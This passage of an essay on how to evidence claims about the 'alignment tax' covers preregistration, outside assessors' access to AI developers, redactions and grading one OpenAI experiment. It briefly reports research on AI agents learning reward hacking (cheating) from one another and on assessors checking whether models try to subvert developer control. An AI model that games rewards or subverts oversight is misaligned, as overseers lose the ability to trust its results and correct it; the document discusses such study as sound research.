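
A developer could honestly calculate any one of these four, but publishing them all shows that the sign of the tax depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

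A recent estimate of AI progress is a milder case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. All the figures are above 1, so it is much clearer that the pace increased than by how much.

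### Choosing the analysis in advance

Preregistration removes most of this freedom, because the researcher chooses the analysis before seeing the results. It suits AI experiments well because they are mostly code, so a researcher can write the analysis program before collecting any data.

For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) preregistered 17 experiments on whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Before each experiment, Vaid committed a protocol to the project's repository. The protocol fixed the design, the number of agents, the main outcome, the comparisons and the analysis code, and gave the range of results each hypothesis predicted. Vaid set the sample sizes by simulating experiments with the rates seen in earlier ones.

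Vaid could still learn and make changes while using the protocols. In the first experiment, only 78 per cent of the submissions that an automatic detector flagged were cheating. Vaid revised the detector, and in the next six experiments the figure was at least 99 per cent. A later experiment separated two changes that an earlier one had made together. When Vaid had to amend a protocol during an experiment, the amendment included a date and a reason.

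Before fitting any combined model, Vaid wrote a plan to combine ten comparisons in two ways. Seeing a teammate's accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119 under one method and by 63 under the other. A researcher who wanted a striking number could have published only the first. Vaid treats the first as the main estimate but reports both.

The protocols are in Vaid's own repository, and Vaid plans to release them only with the published article. Until then, readers have to trust the description. Even after the release, the dates in a repository are weak evidence, because its owner can alter them.

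A developer whose protocol contains trade secrets could publish a cryptographic hash of it before the experiment and the protocol itself afterwards. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so anyone could check that the published protocol matches the hash. But a developer could also register ten protocols and reveal only the one that worked. An outside registry should therefore count the protocols, and the developer should report the outcome of each.

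Preregistration doesn't guarantee that anyone publishes a disappointing result. A registered report does more, because a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the article whatever the result. A developer could make a similar agreement with an outside assessor.

### Who could check?

Independent researchers can replicate a training method on open models, but they need inside access to check a company's staff costs, abandoned measures or unreleased control versions. Outside assessors have recently begun to get this kind of access.

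In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Сизов (2026) quotes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on a Ukrainian news site. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

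METR's estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving shows what such access can achieve. Over 11 weeks, the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing. METR could therefore compare the capabilities of Anthropic's models, and some of the same records would help in calculating an alignment tax, though METR did not use them for that.

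The public saw much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the narrow categories in the October terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". An assessor's conclusion under these conditions is better than the developer's word, but other researchers can't examine it as they could a replication.

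An assessor can still correct a misleading summary. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer who writes that a safety measure lowers performance by "less than 2 points" could mislead readers in the same way if its estimate is 1.97.

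OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but their stated subjects don't include the effect of safety measures on capability. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes their access as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

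The terms differ between assessors:

- *Apollo Research* has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and it will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
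- *METR* will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can sample checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. With a wider remit, it could use them to see how capability changed as training went on.
- *Transluce* has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests and accepts no payment from the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out an important restriction: it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The control version in a matched comparison is almost always such a model, because nobody releases a product without its safety training just to serve as a baseline.
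- *Goodfire* will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings.

A modest change would make these arrangements useful for claims about the alignment tax. The assessor would keep the developer's preregistered protocols, confirm that the control version had the same computing power and data, and publish the difference between the two scores with its interval. The scores of an unreleased model may be sensitive, but the difference reveals much less. An assessor who assessed several companies could then compare their results. METR has already organised one exercise of this kind, on the risks of AI agents inside companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants.

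### Is the standard too slow?

New models appear so often that a careful study may describe one that nobody uses any more. This is a serious problem for claims about a particular product, but a training technique can outlast many models. Developers have used RLHF since before ChatGPT, so a careful 2022 study of its alignment tax would have stayed useful for years.

The first steps are also quick. Setting the benchmarks and the margin in advance takes hours, and a matched comparison on a small model costs little for a company that trains large ones. Vaid's November 2026 paper includes experiments on Claude Opus 5.5, whose system card Anthropic had published only in September.

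Replication and adoption take longer, and some measures will become obsolete before anyone can establish that their alignment tax is negative. A developer can still use such a measure and publish the weaker claim. It doesn't need that proof before making its models safer, because a measure that prevents serious harm may be worth using even if it lowers performance by a few points.

### Does it ask too much of gains?

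Supporters of safety measures could object that people say safety is expensive on much thinner evidence. The answer is to grade those claims in the same way:

- The 31-point loss that Huang and colleagues found after training on short refusals is anecdotal evidence, because they had no neutral version. They can say that this training harmed this model, but not that refusing harmful requests was the cause.
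- The survey that called a loss of reasoning ability inevitable made a claim that no grade supports, because a single well-tested exception would refute it.
- ACT's survey of small technology companies is also anecdotal, and the companies, like ACT itself, have a financial interest in the result.
- The 5.1-point gap between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on a programming benchmark comes from a matched design, because only the safeguards differ. With an interval that excluded zero, it would support the claim that the stricter safeguards lowered the score on that benchmark.

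A reported gain and a reported loss with the same evidence grade can deserve different levels of confidence if real gains are rarer than real losses. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 per cent of safety measures improve capability, 40 per cent reduce it and the rest have no effect. Tests detect 80 per cent of real effects. When a measure has no effect, they falsely report a gain 2.5 per cent of the time and a loss 2.5 per cent of the time, and there are no other false reports. Among 1,000 measures, the tests correctly identify 80 gains and 320 losses, and report about 12 false gains and 12 false losses. This means 87 per cent of reported gains are real, compared with 96 per cent of reported losses.

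Someone who expects gains to be rare can reasonably want a replication before believing a report of one. The same caution should apply to reported losses for anyone who expects those to be rare. This is a reason for people to state their expectations openly, not to demand better experiments from only one side.

### Grading one claim

OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits is a good test of the standard because its design is stronger than most. Jagadeesh and colleagues reported no evidence of lost capability. A supporter of the negative-tax claim might go further and say that the training made the model more capable.

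The baseline, ordinary training with equal computing power, is strong, and the safety gain is well documented.

The gains on GPQA (a science test) and SWE-Bench Pro (a software engineering test) come from one training run of each version, so the smaller gain, on GPQA, could be due to chance. With three runs of each version and the same average gain, the GPQA result would be statistically significant after correction for four tests, even if the standard deviation of scores between runs were 1.5 points.

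To claim that no capability was lost, a developer needs to decide in advance on a margin, the largest loss that would not matter. If the researchers had chosen 1 point, the lower end of the 90 per cent interval would have to be above −1 to rule out a larger loss. The lower end is about +2.6 for GPQA, +5.2 for SWE-Bench Pro and −0.2 for the mathematics competition, so all three pass. For instruction following, a skill that matters to almost every user, it is −2.7, so the experiment does not rule out a loss of more than 1 point.

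To attribute the gain to the safety rewards, OpenAI would need to publish the same scores for its control model, which it trained on the same conversations without those rewards. To account for the full alignment tax, it would also need to report the staff time spent writing and checking the conversations, any other capability tests it ran, and any training mixtures it tried and dropped.

The evidence is therefore graded "matched" for the training mixture as a whole, but only "anecdotal" for the safety rewards within it. OpenAI could fairly say that, in one run, replacing 5 per cent of ordinary training with this programme raised its model's scores on two of four capability tests. That is not yet enough to claim that rewarding good behaviour makes models more capable.

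The control model's scores and a few more runs could raise the grade for the rewards to "matched". A grade of "general" would require repeating the experiment on other model families and sizes, with a margin fixed beforehand. If OpenAI published the conversations and the scoring method, an outside team could repeat the experiment on an open model and release both versions.
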